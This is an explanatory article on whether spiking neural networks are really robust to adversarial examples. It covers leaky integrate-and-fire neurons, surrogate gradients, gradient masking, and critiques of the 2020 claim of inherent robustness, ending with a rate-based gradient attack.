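# Adversarial robustness claims for spiking neural networks

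## Spiking neurons, surrogate gradients and gradient masking

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose units communicate in pulses. A unit in a conventional network outputs a continuous number, typically from a ReLU, a function that keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. A unit in a spiking network outputs 1 (a spike) or 0 at each of a series of time steps, so the information lies in how many spikes it sends and when. Neuroscientists use such networks to model the brain, and engineers want them because they save energy. Multiplying a weight by a spike amounts to reading out the weight, and silent units use very little energy on suitable chips. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in which a spiking network used 102 millijoules per image and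 a conventional network used 1,035.

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify them. Since about 2018 researchers have reported that spiking networks resist such inputs better than conventional ones, and in 2020 Sharmin and colleagues argued that this resistance is inherent. But most strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input raises the network's error fastest, and a spike has no usable derivative. An attack on a spiking network may therefore fail because the network is robust or because the attacker computed a bad gradient. Using stronger attacks, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* that the field had significantly overestimated the robustness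 of spiking networks.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of the networks in this literature consist of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. Such a neuron keeps a running sum of its input, the membrane potential, and a little of the sum leaks away at every step. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, trace the model to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and found that it behaved roughly like a circuit of a resistor and a capacitor. In discrete time the neuron follows two equations:

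U[t] = β·U[t−1] + W·X[t] − θ·S[t−1]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here U is the membrane potential and β the leak factor, the share of the potential that survives from one step to the next. X is the input, W its weight and θ the threshold. S is the output, and the last term of the upper equation subtracts the threshold from the potential if the neuron fired one step earlier. In a full network X is a whole vector of spikes from the previous layer, but one input is enough to watch the neuron work. Take the sample values that Eshraghian and colleagues use in their code, β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1, start from zero and hold the input at 1:

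| Step | Left over after the leak | Weighted input | Reset | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.36 | yes |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.72 | no |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.15 | yes |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.53 | no |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 | no |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.38 | yes |

The neuron fires at steps 3, 5 and 8. Raising the input from 1 to 1.005 shifts all the potentials slightly, but the neuron still fires at steps 3, 5 and 8, so the next layer receives the same signal. With an input of 1.06, the potential first crosses the threshold one step earlier, and the spikes come at steps 2, 5 and 7. A change to the input doesn't affect the output until it is large enough to change when some neuron crosses its threshold, and then the output jumps.

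The details vary between papers. Setting β = 1 removes the leak, which gives a plain integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron. Some papers reset the potential by subtracting the threshold (a "soft" reset), while others set it to zero (a "hard" reset). Wang and colleagues also multiply the input by one minus the leak factor. The last layer often does not spike. Its units sum their weighted incoming spikes over the whole run, and the class with the largest total is the prediction. Runs are short, often four or eight time steps.

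### Getting an image in, and training the network

A spiking network has to convert an image's pixel values into spikes. Direct encoding feeds each pixel's value to the first layer as a constant current at every time step, like the constant input above, and that layer produces the spikes. Poisson encoding turns each pixel into a random spike train. A pixel of brightness 0.7 sends a spike with probability 0.7 at each step, so over many steps its average rate approaches its brightness.

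Direct encoding needs fewer time steps than Poisson encoding, and Xu and colleagues report that it cuts latency by a factor of 5 to 100. It also makes attacks simpler, because each pixel enters the network as an ordinary number and the attacker can calculate how the error depends on it. Poisson encoding first turns the pixel into random binary spikes, a step the attacker has to approximate, averaging over many random encodings.

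Conversion is one of the two main ways to get a trained spiking network. It starts from a trained conventional network, keeps the weights and replaces the ReLUs with spiking neurons. The thresholds are then set so that each neuron's firing rate roughly matches the activation of the unit it replaces. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, do this layer by layer. They run batches of training images through the network for 100 time steps, record the summed input to the neurons, and set the threshold at the 99.7th percentile of that distribution. Then they scale all the thresholds down so that more spikes get through. Eshraghian and colleagues point out that, with conversion in general, the match is only approximate and usually takes many time steps.

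The alternative is to train the spiking network directly. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, showed that the LIF equations describe a recurrent network, one whose state at each step depends on its state a step earlier. One can therefore unroll it into a deep network with a copy for every time step, and send the error backwards through layers and steps alike. This is backpropagation through time. For a single weight and a single step the chain rule gives

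∂L/∂W = ∂L/∂S · ∂S/∂U · ∂U/∂W

where L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The trouble sits in the middle factor. S is a step function of U, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite or undefined. One zero in the product makes the product zero. Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, tried training a small network with the actual derivative anyway. As expected, no gradient reached the hidden layer and the network performed poorly.

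The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The neuron still either fires or doesn't in the forward pass, but the backward pass replaces ∂S/∂U with the slope of a smoother function. A common choice for this slope is a triangle, max(0, 1 − |U − θ|), which equals 1 at the threshold and falls to 0 at a distance of 1 on either side. Other papers use a rectangle, an exponential, or the slope of a sigmoid or an arctangent.

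Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, found that in a network with several layers, the surrogate gradient is generally not the gradient of any surrogate loss. Following it is therefore not guaranteed to increase or decrease any particular function, including the network's own loss. Neftci and colleagues had earlier suggested thinking of the surrogate as the true gradient of a virtual loss. They plotted the loss of a tiny network, with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, along the line from its initial to its trained weights. The real loss had flat stretches where the gradient vanished, but adding up the surrogate gradient along the line gave a smooth curve, which they took as the virtual loss. Gygax and Zenke found that this interpretation does work for a single neuron with a noisy threshold,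 where the slope of the firing probability equals the surrogate if the surrogate's shape matches the noise.

The choice of surrogate hardly seems to matter for training. Zenke and Vogels varied its shape and steepness and saw little change in the best accuracy the network reached. The exceptions were a constant surrogate, which did no better than a network without a hidden layer, and a surrogate with too large a scale, which disrupted learning when gradients also flowed back through the resets or recurrent connections. Within those limits, almost any surrogate that peaked around the threshold worked, so it was natural for people attacking a spiking network to reuse the one it was trained with.

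### Attacks, and how papers score them

An attacker computes the same chain of derivatives, but holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. If the attacker uses the surrogate from training, this is the standard surrogate attack, which papers label STBP (spatio-temporal backpropagation). The attacker uses the resulting gradient to estimate which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, though this estimate can be wrong.

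How far the pixels may move depends on the perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any one of them. The usual value is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), spends this allowance in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond ε:

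xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts at a random point within the bound. Auto-PGD (APGD) adds momentum and sets its step size automatically, reducing it when the loss stops rising fast enough.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a tiny gradient with the right sign works as well as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves the pixel unchanged. An attacker who used the true derivative of the spike in FGSM would get the original image back and measure no loss of accuracy.

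These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs and either searches for adversarial examples by querying the network repeatedly or builds them on a substitute network, hoping they also fool the original.

The main defence is adversarial training. At every training step, the trainer makes new adversarial examples against the current network and teaches it to classify them correctly. The goal is to find weights that minimise the loss after an attacker has maximised it within ε. For spiking networks, this inner attack usually uses little compute, either a single step or five to ten steps of PGD with the ordinary training surrogate. Wang and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. If the surrogate yields weak adversarial examples, the network trains on weak examples,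 so a poor gradient weakens both the defence and the test of it.

Papers report their results in two currencies. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up misclassified, and its meaning depends on which images the researchers attacked. Xu and colleagues ran their CIFAR attacks on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly beforehand. Özdenizci and Legenstein report robust accuracy on the whole test set. With C for the accuracy on unaltered images and s for the success rate on correctly classified ones,

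robust accuracy = C · (1 − s)

If the attack success rate s covers all test images, including those misclassified before the attack, robust accuracy is 1 − s. The gap between this rate and one that covers only correctly classified images grows as clean accuracy C falls. One of Özdenizci and Legenstein's networks scored 70.0% on unaltered images from CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of the benchmark, and 18.6% under FGSM at ε = 8/255. The attack's success rate was therefore 73.4% over the images the network had classified correctly and 81.4% over all images.

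### Gradient masking

Conventional networks looked robust because of bad gradients before spiking networks did. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for conventional networks that were accepted at the ICLR conference that year, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples within the perturbation bound. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Plain adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

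They distinguished three ways a gradient can fail, and a spiking network is open to all of them. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because an operation in the network, such as the spike, has no derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. A single random draw gives a poor estimate of the true direction, and Poisson encoding makes a new draw on every run. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, and unrolling a network over time makes it deeper. Eshraghian and colleagues note that a gradient travelling back n steps along a neuron's potential is multiplied by βⁿ, where β is the leak factor. Over eight steps, a leak factor of 0.9 leaves 43% of the gradient, and one of 0.5 leaves 0.4%.

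Athalye and colleagues proposed to overcome shattered gradients by running the forward pass normally and replacing the part that causes them with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. Surrogate gradients work the same way, so an ordinary attack on a spiking network already includes the standard remedy for shattered gradients. This may be one reason why researchers were slow to suspect masking. But the remedy depends on the quality of the approximation. Athalye and colleagues required it to resemble the function it replaces, and warned that such attacks often need more iterations because each step is slightly inaccurate.

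They also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. The first is that FGSM, which takes one step, beats PGD, which takes many, probably because the longer attack has got stuck. The second is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. The third is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, even though it can turn any image into any other. The fourth is that random sampling within ε finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed. The fifth is that a much larger ε does not bring a much higher success rate.

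Xu and colleagues' measurements include a clear example of the last sign. They used surrogate gradients to train a VGG-16 (a common convolutional design) as a spiking network on CIFAR-100, with no defence. They then attacked it with APGD, leaving the forward pass untouched and changing only the surrogate. With a "fast sigmoid" surrogate, the attack succeeded on 17.8% of images at ε = 0.0062 and on 19.7% at ε = 0.031, a rise of only about two percentage points for a fivefold increase in ε. With the arctangent surrogate, the success rate rose from 61.8% to 99.0%. Someone who ran only the fast-sigmoid attack could have reported this undefended network as robust.

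Training, by contrast, tolerates almost any reasonable surrogate, probably because the weights can adjust to the surrogate's signal over many thousands of updates. An attacker works with fixed weights and needs the right direction to perturb one particular image.

The five tests are good for catching a bad evaluation but much weaker as proof of a sound one, because a network can pass them all and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that the tests might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had nonetheless begun to treat them as sufficient.

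### One neuron and two attackers

A single neuron can illustrate the whole difficulty. Suppose its threshold is 1 and its potential is 0.6, so it does not spike, and that a spike would push the network towards the wrong class. The attacker wants to know whether to raise the neuron's input.

At a potential of 0.6, the true derivative of the spike is 0, which gives an attacker no guidance. An attacker using a triangular surrogate computes max(0, 1 − |0.6 − 1|) = 0.6, which is positive, so the attack raises the input. Another attacker uses a rectangular surrogate that extends only 0.25 on either side of the threshold. The potential is 0.4 below the threshold, so this surrogate is 0. The chain rule then multiplies every gradient passing through the neuron by zero, and the neuron contributes nothing to the gradient at any pixel. A change to the image that adds 0.4 to the input would still bring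 the potential to 1 and make the neuron fire, but the attacker cannot find this route to an adversarial example from the narrow rectangle's gradient.

A narrow rectangle can block most gradient paths through a full network, but seldom all of them, because some neurons always lie close to the threshold. SNN-RAT, a spiking network that Ding and colleagues hardened by adversarial training, classifies 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked it with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy fell only to 89% when the attack used a rectangle reaching 0.25 either side of the threshold, but to 45% when the rectangle reached 1 either side.

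A surrogate can be too wide. A very wide one gives gradients to neurons that no permitted change to the input could push across their thresholds, and these gradients mislead the attack. On a network that Özdenizci and Legenstein had converted from an adversarially trained conventional one, the ranking of the same two rectangles reversed, with the narrow one leaving 43% accuracy and the wide one 74%. The best width depends on how far the potentials in a given network usually are from their thresholds, which an attacker does not know in advance. Özdenizci and Legenstein therefore attack every image with a range of surrogates and count it as robust only if every attack fails.

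### Fewer adversarial examples, or better hidden ones

Calling a network robust can thus mean that fewer adversarial examples exist within ε of the test images, or that they exist in the usual numbers but are harder to find. Both can be partly true of the same network. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a paper on defending conventional networks, draws this distinction and gives a rough way to test for it. If black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, the defence is probably making adversarial examples harder to find. If a network holds up well against white-box attacks and fairly well against black-box ones, both effects may be present.

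Robust accuracy under a given attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because the attack may miss perturbations that would change the network's classification. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack therefore refutes a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If a spiking network really has fewer adversarial examples within ε, an attack with a better surrogate gradient should find few that the earlier attack missed. If the examples exist but the earlier surrogate made them hard to find, a better one will lower the measured robust accuracy without any change to the network's weights.

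## The 2020 claim that spiking networks are inherently robust

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran, 2018), the first paper to attack spiking networks with adversarial examples, found that a few well-chosen changes could ruin their accuracy. The idea that spiking protects a network came from a group at Purdue University, which published mixed results in 2019 and made a much stronger claim in 2020.

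### Flipping spikes one at a time

Bagheri and colleagues used a very small network, with 256 input neurons, one for each pixel of a 16-by-16 image of a handwritten digit, and one output neuron for each class. The output neurons were probabilistic, so a higher membrane potential made a spike more likely but never certain. The likelihood of a given output is therefore a smooth function that can be calculated exactly, so an attacker doesn't need a surrogate gradient.

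Their attack changed the input spike trains rather than the pixels. It targeted the least likely class and, at each step, added or removed (flipped) the single spike that would most raise that class's likelihood, until it reached its limit on changes. In one test, the network had to distinguish the digits 5 and 7 over eight time steps, with 2,048 places where an input spike could occur. Ten flips reduced its accuracy to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Adversarial training raised that to 87%. In a separate test with four digits, random flips did far less harm than the same number of chosen flips.

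The network was also considerably easier to fool when each pixel sent only one spike, whose timing encoded brightness, than when brightness set the firing rate. With one spike per pixel, removing that spike deletes everything the network receives about the pixel.

Bagheri and colleagues did not attack a conventional network for comparison, so their results can't settle whether spikes help or hurt robustness. But they showed that a spiking network can have many adversarial examples close to ordinary inputs, using an attack that gradient masking could not have weakened.

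### Mixed results in 2019

In *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019) compared spiking networks with conventional ones, and on a larger scale. They trained three versions of VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10: a conventional network, a converted spiking network with integrate-and-fire neurons, and a spiking network with leaky neurons trained directly by backpropagation over 70 time steps. Both spiking versions received Poisson input.

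The group wanted to avoid calculating gradients through spikes. It therefore copied the weights of the trained spiking network into a conventional network with the same layout, averaged each pixel's spike train into a rate, and ran an ordinary attack on this stand-in. The spiking network then had to classify the resulting images. With FGSM at ε = 8/255, accuracy changed as follows:

| Network | Unaltered images | White-box FGSM | Loss in points |
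|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 89.5% | 61.7% | 27.8 |
| Converted | 85.6% | 42.1% | 43.5 |
| Trained with spikes | 87.1% | 51.6% | 35.5 |

Both spiking networks did worse than the conventional one. This is remarkable given how crude the attack on them was. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, rated its effectiveness as low because it ignores how gradients run through time. Yet an attack that left out time and spikes altogether cost the spiking networks more accuracy than the exact gradient cost the conventional one. (In a targeted attack, which pushes each image towards one particular wrong class, the order was the other way round.)

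In the black-box tests, Sharmin and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separately trained network and gave the same examples to all three targets. The spiking targets lost less accuracy than the conventional one. They conjectured that the randomness of spiking computation gives it some intrinsic resistance. Another possible explanation is that the examples transferred better to the conventional target because it most resembled the source network, which always used ReLUs, even when its weights came from a spiking network.

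The 2019 results also hint that the attacks were weak in general. The group ran its iterative attack with two, five and seven steps, and the loss of accuracy hardly changed. More steps normally make an attack stronger, as the group notes in the paper.

### Three networks and a new attack

*Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) made the claim famous. Like the 2019 study, it compared a conventional network, a converted spiking network and a directly trained spiking network, with Poisson input for the spiking ones. This time the group used VGG5 and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and VGG11 on CIFAR-100. The main attacks were FGSM and seven-step PGD, both at ε = 8/255.

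The change was in the white-box attack. The group now ran the actual spiking network on Poisson input instead of swapping its spiking neurons for ReLUs. It backpropagated with a surrogate gradient and combined the contributions from all time steps into one gradient for the image. This was an early form of the standard surrogate attack, and most later papers used much the same test.

Under PGD, the conventional network and the directly trained spiking network kept these accuracies:

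| Test | Conventional | Spiking |
|---|---|---|
| VGG5 on CIFAR-10, white-box | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| VGG5 on CIFAR-10, black-box | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-100, white-box | 8.5% | 6.3% |

The black-box row gives 9.3%, but a second table in the paper, comparing sources of adversarial examples, gives 4.7% for the same result. The spiking network leads with either figure, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

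The paper concluded from results like these that spiking networks are more accurate under gradient-based attacks than their conventional counterparts, "particularly in blackbox attack scenario", as its abstract puts it. The abstract also calls them a "potential candidate" for inherent robustness. "Inherent" here means that the resistance comes from the way spiking networks compute, without any adversarial training. The group proposed two mechanisms that could produce it.

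### Coarse inputs and leaky neurons

One proposed cause is the Poisson encoder. Over T time steps a pixel can produce between 0 and T spikes, so its average rate can take only T + 1 values. With ten steps the rate moves in jumps of 0.1, while an attacker at ε = 8/255 can shift a pixel's brightness by at most 0.031. Rounding should remove many such shifts. In support, the group showed that spiking networks kept more of their accuracy under attack when they ran for fewer time steps.

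The argument is sound for a single pixel, and the encoder's randomness strengthens it, but that randomness hides much less of an attack spread over many pixels. The average rate of a mid-grey pixel over T steps has a standard deviation of 0.5/√T, which stays above 0.031 until T reaches about 250. With fewer steps, the noise on one pixel is typically larger than any change the attacker may make to it. But an attacker changes thousands of pixels at once, all in directions that push the network the same way, whereas the noise on different pixels is independent and mostly cancels. If a neuron adds up 1,000 mid-grey pixels with equal weights over ten time steps, the perturbation contributes about 31 to the sum, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 5. The randomness also disturbs the attacker's gradient, a different effect that later tests of Poisson input had to separate from this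 one.

The other proposed cause is the leak. If a perturbation adds a little to a neuron's input at every time step, the effect builds up in an integrate-and-fire neuron but mostly drains away in a leaky one. For example, if the leak factor is 0.9 and the perturbation adds δ per step, the potential never shifts by more than 10δ. Without a leak, it would shift by 100δ after a hundred steps (ignoring resets). The group found that networks with a stronger leak were more accurate under attack. They also reported that leaky neurons reduced the norm (overall size) of the perturbation from 0.6 to 0.3.

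Halving the perturbation helps only if the signal doesn't shrink with it. Below the threshold, a leaky neuron is linear and damps the ordinary input by the same factor as the perturbation, so any advantage has to come from the threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.9, a constant weighted input below 0.1 never makes the neuron fire, whereas a neuron without a leak would fire at the twelfth step on an input of 0.09. The leak can therefore keep small disturbances from making an otherwise quiet neuron fire. Whether this protects a whole network has to be tested experimentally, and Bu (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, later concluded from a dedicated attack that rate-coded networks of leaky neurons are not secure.

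Together, the two mechanisms gave the group an explanation for its 2019 finding that directly trained spiking networks were more robust than converted ones. Directly trained networks use leaky neurons and need few time steps, while converted networks use neurons without a leak and need many.

The evidence for both mechanisms is limited because it comes entirely from black-box attacks, using adversarial examples the group had made on a conventional network. A spiking network that runs for many steps without a leak behaves almost like a network of ReLUs, since its firing rates closely follow the ReLU activations. Removing time steps or adding leak weakens this resemblance. Adversarial examples usually transfer better between similar networks, so either change could lower the attack's success merely by making the two networks less alike. Attacking each spiking network directly, with its own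 time steps and leak, could have shown whether these changes improved robustness or only reduced transfer.

### Small margins and borrowed examples

The white-box figures bear most directly on inherent robustness. On VGG5, the attack reduced the conventional network's accuracy to 1.8% and the spiking network's to 3.8%. On CIFAR-100, the conventional network was ahead by about two percentage points. Neither network is robust in any useful sense, and a stronger attack could not have lowered the spiking network's accuracy on VGG5 much further.

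The two attacks were also not equally good, because PGD follows the exact gradient on a conventional network but an approximation on a spiking one. If the approximation was slightly off for a few images in a hundred, that would be enough to produce the whole difference on VGG5.

There is some evidence in the paper that the approximation was indeed off. Its second table gives the accuracy of a directly trained spiking network on PGD examples from various sources. Examples from a conventional network left it with 9.7%. Examples from a sister network, which had the same design and the same kind of training but a different random start, left it with 17.0%. One would expect the sister to be the better substitute, since it shares the target's neurons and input encoding as well as its layout. The likeliest reason why it was the worse one is that the surrogate gave poorer directions than the exact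 gradient of the conventional network, by enough to outweigh the family resemblance. (The main table has 16.0% for transferred PGD on VGG5, another sign that its figures and those of the second table shouldn't be mixed. The comparison between sources stays within one table.)

The converted network was an even worse source of adversarial examples. The same spiking target kept 43.6% accuracy against its PGD examples and 38.8% against its one-step FGSM examples. FGSM outperforming PGD is the first of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. It is weaker evidence here than in a white-box test, because a many-step attack can overfit its source network and transfer poorly to others. Still, both odd results suggest gradient masking.

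The 2020 results also fit badly with the group's 2019 results, in which adversarial examples from spiking networks were much stronger than examples from conventional ones. When the group raised ε from 8/255 to 64/255 in a targeted attack, the spiking network's loss of accuracy rose from 6 to 22 points with examples from a conventional network, and from 6 to 50 points with examples from a second spiking network. The networks and some of the attacks differed between the two papers, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the most obvious change is in how the attacker computed a gradient for a spiking network. In 2019 the spiking weights were placed in a network of ReLUs with ordinary derivatives, while in 2020 the gradient passed through surrogates and time steps. The 2019 method is supposedly cruder, but it may have guided the attack better. Özdenizci and Legenstein later revived a version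 of it as one of the approximations that their combined attack tries on every image.

Liang and colleagues, in a preprint released two months before the Purdue group's, found that their surrogate was so narrow that the gradient at the network's input was sometimes zero everywhere. When this happened, their attack flipped a limited number of input spikes at random and continued. With this and a few other fixes, it succeeded more than 99% of the time on most of their benchmarks. They still concluded that spiking networks are more robust than conventional ones, so the Purdue results were not the only support for that belief.

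Masking explains at most part of the 2020 results. The white-box attack on VGG5 reduced accuracy to 3.8%, lower than any transferred attack did, so the surrogate gradients must have been good enough for nearly all images. Slightly poor gradients can explain the spiking networks' small lead in the white-box test. Their larger lead in the black-box test is more simply explained by the examples having come from a conventional network. Xu and colleagues later found that examples from ordinary white-box attacks seldom fool both a spiking and a non-spiking model, as one would expect if the two kinds of network have different weak spots. Some of the black-box advantage may still be real. When Özdenizci and Legenstein used an attack that only queries its target and needs no source network, a conventional network failed sooner than the spiking networks they had converted from it.

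### From a qualified result to a premise

The group qualified its conclusion, since it had tested only gradient-based attacks on VGG and ResNet networks and the two CIFAR datasets, and it called for further work with other attacks and architectures. Much of the later literature repeated the word "inherent" without these limits. The following year, *HIRE-SNN* (Kundu, 2021) referred to "inherently-robust SNNs trained on rate-coded inputs" as a known class of networks and used them as its baseline. In November 2025, *MPD-SGR* (2025), a paper on a new training method, still listed noise filtering and random coding among the reasons spiking networks are robust.

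Özdenizci and Legenstein were among the first to object to the method. They called the 2020 evaluation and those of two later defences "naive" because the attacker had used only the surrogate from training. They also disputed the belief that direct training yields more robust networks than conversion, which they described in 2023 as widely accepted. Under their combined attack, with ε = 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD, a VGG11 they had trained directly on adversarial examples kept 6.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one they had converted from an adversarially trained conventional network and then fine-tuned on adversarial examples kept 13.2%.

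That comparison doesn't simply reverse the earlier finding, because the converted network came from one that had been adversarially trained. When Özdenizci and Legenstein started from a conventional network without adversarial training and fine-tuned it in the same way, the resulting spiking network kept only 0.7%. The robustness evidently came from the original network's adversarial training and survived the conversion. That earlier training mattered much more than whether the spiking network was converted.

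They also tested undefended spiking networks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using direct encoding and half the usual perturbation bound, 4/255. A network of integrate-and-fire neurons that ran for eight steps classified 57.3% of unaltered images correctly and 0.13% under PGD. With slightly leaky neurons and 30 steps, the figures were 59.6% and 0.05%. A third network without adversarial training kept 11.9% accuracy under attack, but it used Poisson input instead, so the attacker had to estimate a gradient through random spikes.

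## Leaky neurons, firing rates and spike timing

Sharmin and colleagues (2020) attributed part of the robustness they reported to the leak. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Leak in Spiking Neural Networks*, Chowdhury, Lee and Roy (2020) argued that the leak makes a network more robust to noisy spike trains by removing high-frequency components from a neuron's input. *FEEL-SNN* (2024) based a defence on the leak, replacing the usual fixed leak factor with one that evolves.

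The filtering argument applies to noise that changes between time steps. Under direct encoding, the image and the attacker's perturbation are both constant over time, so a filter that separates fast signals from slow ones can't separate them. Poisson input fluctuates quickly, but the encoder causes that fluctuation, and the attacker's perturbation changes the average. For the time dimension to protect an image classifier, the network probably has to make some use of spike timing.

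### Shuffled spikes

Bu tested whether such networks use spike timing at all. The experiment took trained VGG-11 networks and replaced every neuron with one that sent the same number of spikes in a random order. If the next layer had relied on when the spikes arrived, accuracy should have collapsed. These are averages over ten runs:

| Network | Time steps | Leak factor | Reset | Accuracy | After shuffling |
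|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.0 | soft | 93.25% | 93.36% |
| Directly trained, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1.0 | soft | 92.75% | 92.09% |
| Directly trained, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1.0 | hard | 93.06% | 92.21% |
| Directly trained, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.9 | hard | 93.03% | 92.55% |
| Directly trained, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.5 | hard | 91.48% | 91.23% |
| Directly trained, CIFAR10-DVS | 10 | 0.9 | hard | 77.00% | 75.40% |

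No network lost more than 1.6 percentage points, and Bu concluded that the layers communicate by firing rate. *Advancing Training Efficiency of Deep Spiking Neural Networks through Rate-based Backpropagation* (2024) starts from the same view and trains networks with gradients based on averages over time.

The result is not very surprising for the CIFAR-10 networks, because with direct encoding the data contain no timing to learn from. The input does vary over time in CIFAR10-DVS, which consists of CIFAR-10 pictures converted into the output of an event camera, a sensor whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen. But Bu shuffled only the neurons' spikes and left the camera's events in their original order. A neuron in the first layer could still respond to that order by changing its firing rate. The test therefore shows that the layers hardly use the timing of the spikes they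 send each other, but not how much the network depends on the timing of its input.

### An attack that leaves out time

If the layers exchange only firing rates, an attacker can ignore individual spikes. Bu's Rate Gradient Approximation (RGA) does this by running the spiking network normally, averaging its activity over the time steps, and sending a single gradient back through the averages.

The first step is to describe each layer l by its firing rates r, the number of spikes each neuron sent divided by the number of time steps. The average current into the next layer follows exactly, because the weights act linearly:

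I[l] = W[l] · r[l−1] + b[l]

The chain rule between two layers then has no time index:

∂L/∂r[l−1] = ∂L/∂r[l] · ∂r[l]/∂I[l] · W[l]

Only the middle factor is unknown. It measures how much a neuron's firing rate rises when its average current rises, and it depends on the order in which the current arrives. RGA approximates it with the neuron's response to a constant current.

For an integrate-and-fire neuron this response is simple. A constant current I raises the potential by I per step, so the neuron needs about θ/I steps to reach the threshold θ and its rate is I/θ. The rate can't fall below 0 or exceed 1, which makes the curve a ReLU with a ceiling. Above a current of θ the curve is flat, and its slope would give the attacker no gradient there. When Bu recorded the currents and rates in a trained VGG-11, many neurons lay in that flat region, even though some of them were not firing at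 every step. Real currents vary, and a neuron can receive plenty of current on average and still miss a few steps. RGA therefore stretches the ramp by a factor k, which Bu set to 2:

∂r/∂I = 1/(kθ) for 0 ≤ I ≤ kθ, and 0 otherwise

A leaky neuron takes more work. With a leak factor β and a constant current, its potential after t steps without a spike is

U[t] = I · (1 − βᵗ)/(1 − β)

Setting this equal to θ and solving for t gives the waiting time for a spike. After rounding it up to a whole step, the rate is one divided by it:

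r = 1 / ⌈log_β(1 − (1 − β)θ/I)⌉

If the current I is no larger than (1 − β)θ, the neuron never fires. With a hard reset, the neuron from the beginning (β = 0.9, θ = 1) has a waiting time of 2.1 steps at a current of 0.5. This rounds up to 3 steps, so the firing rate is one third. The rate stays at one third for currents between 0.37 and 0.52. At 0.53, the waiting time falls just below 2 steps and the rate jumps to one half.

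This staircase has the same defect as the spike itself, because its slope is zero on every stair. Without the rounding, the slope would instead be infinite just above (1 − β)θ. RGA replaces the curve with two straight lines. The first has a small slope g, which Bu set to 0.2, and runs from zero to the current at which the neuron starts to fire. The second climbs from there to a rate of 1 at kθ:

∂r/∂I = g for 0 ≤ I ≤ (1 − β)θ

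∂r/∂I = (1 − g(1 − β)θ) / ((k − 1 + β)θ) for (1 − β)θ < I ≤ kθ

and the slope is 0 everywhere else. For β = 0.9 and θ = 1 the slopes are 0.2 and about 0.52. The first line keeps a gradient alive for neurons that are getting some current but too little to fire, which is exactly where a narrow surrogate would block it. With β = 1 the first line vanishes and the formula becomes the one for integrate-and-fire neurons.

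Multiplying these factors from the last layer back to the first gives one gradient for the image. The gradient isn't propagated back through the time steps, so the attacker doesn't have to store the potentials from every step, and a strong leak can't shrink the gradient from one step to the next.

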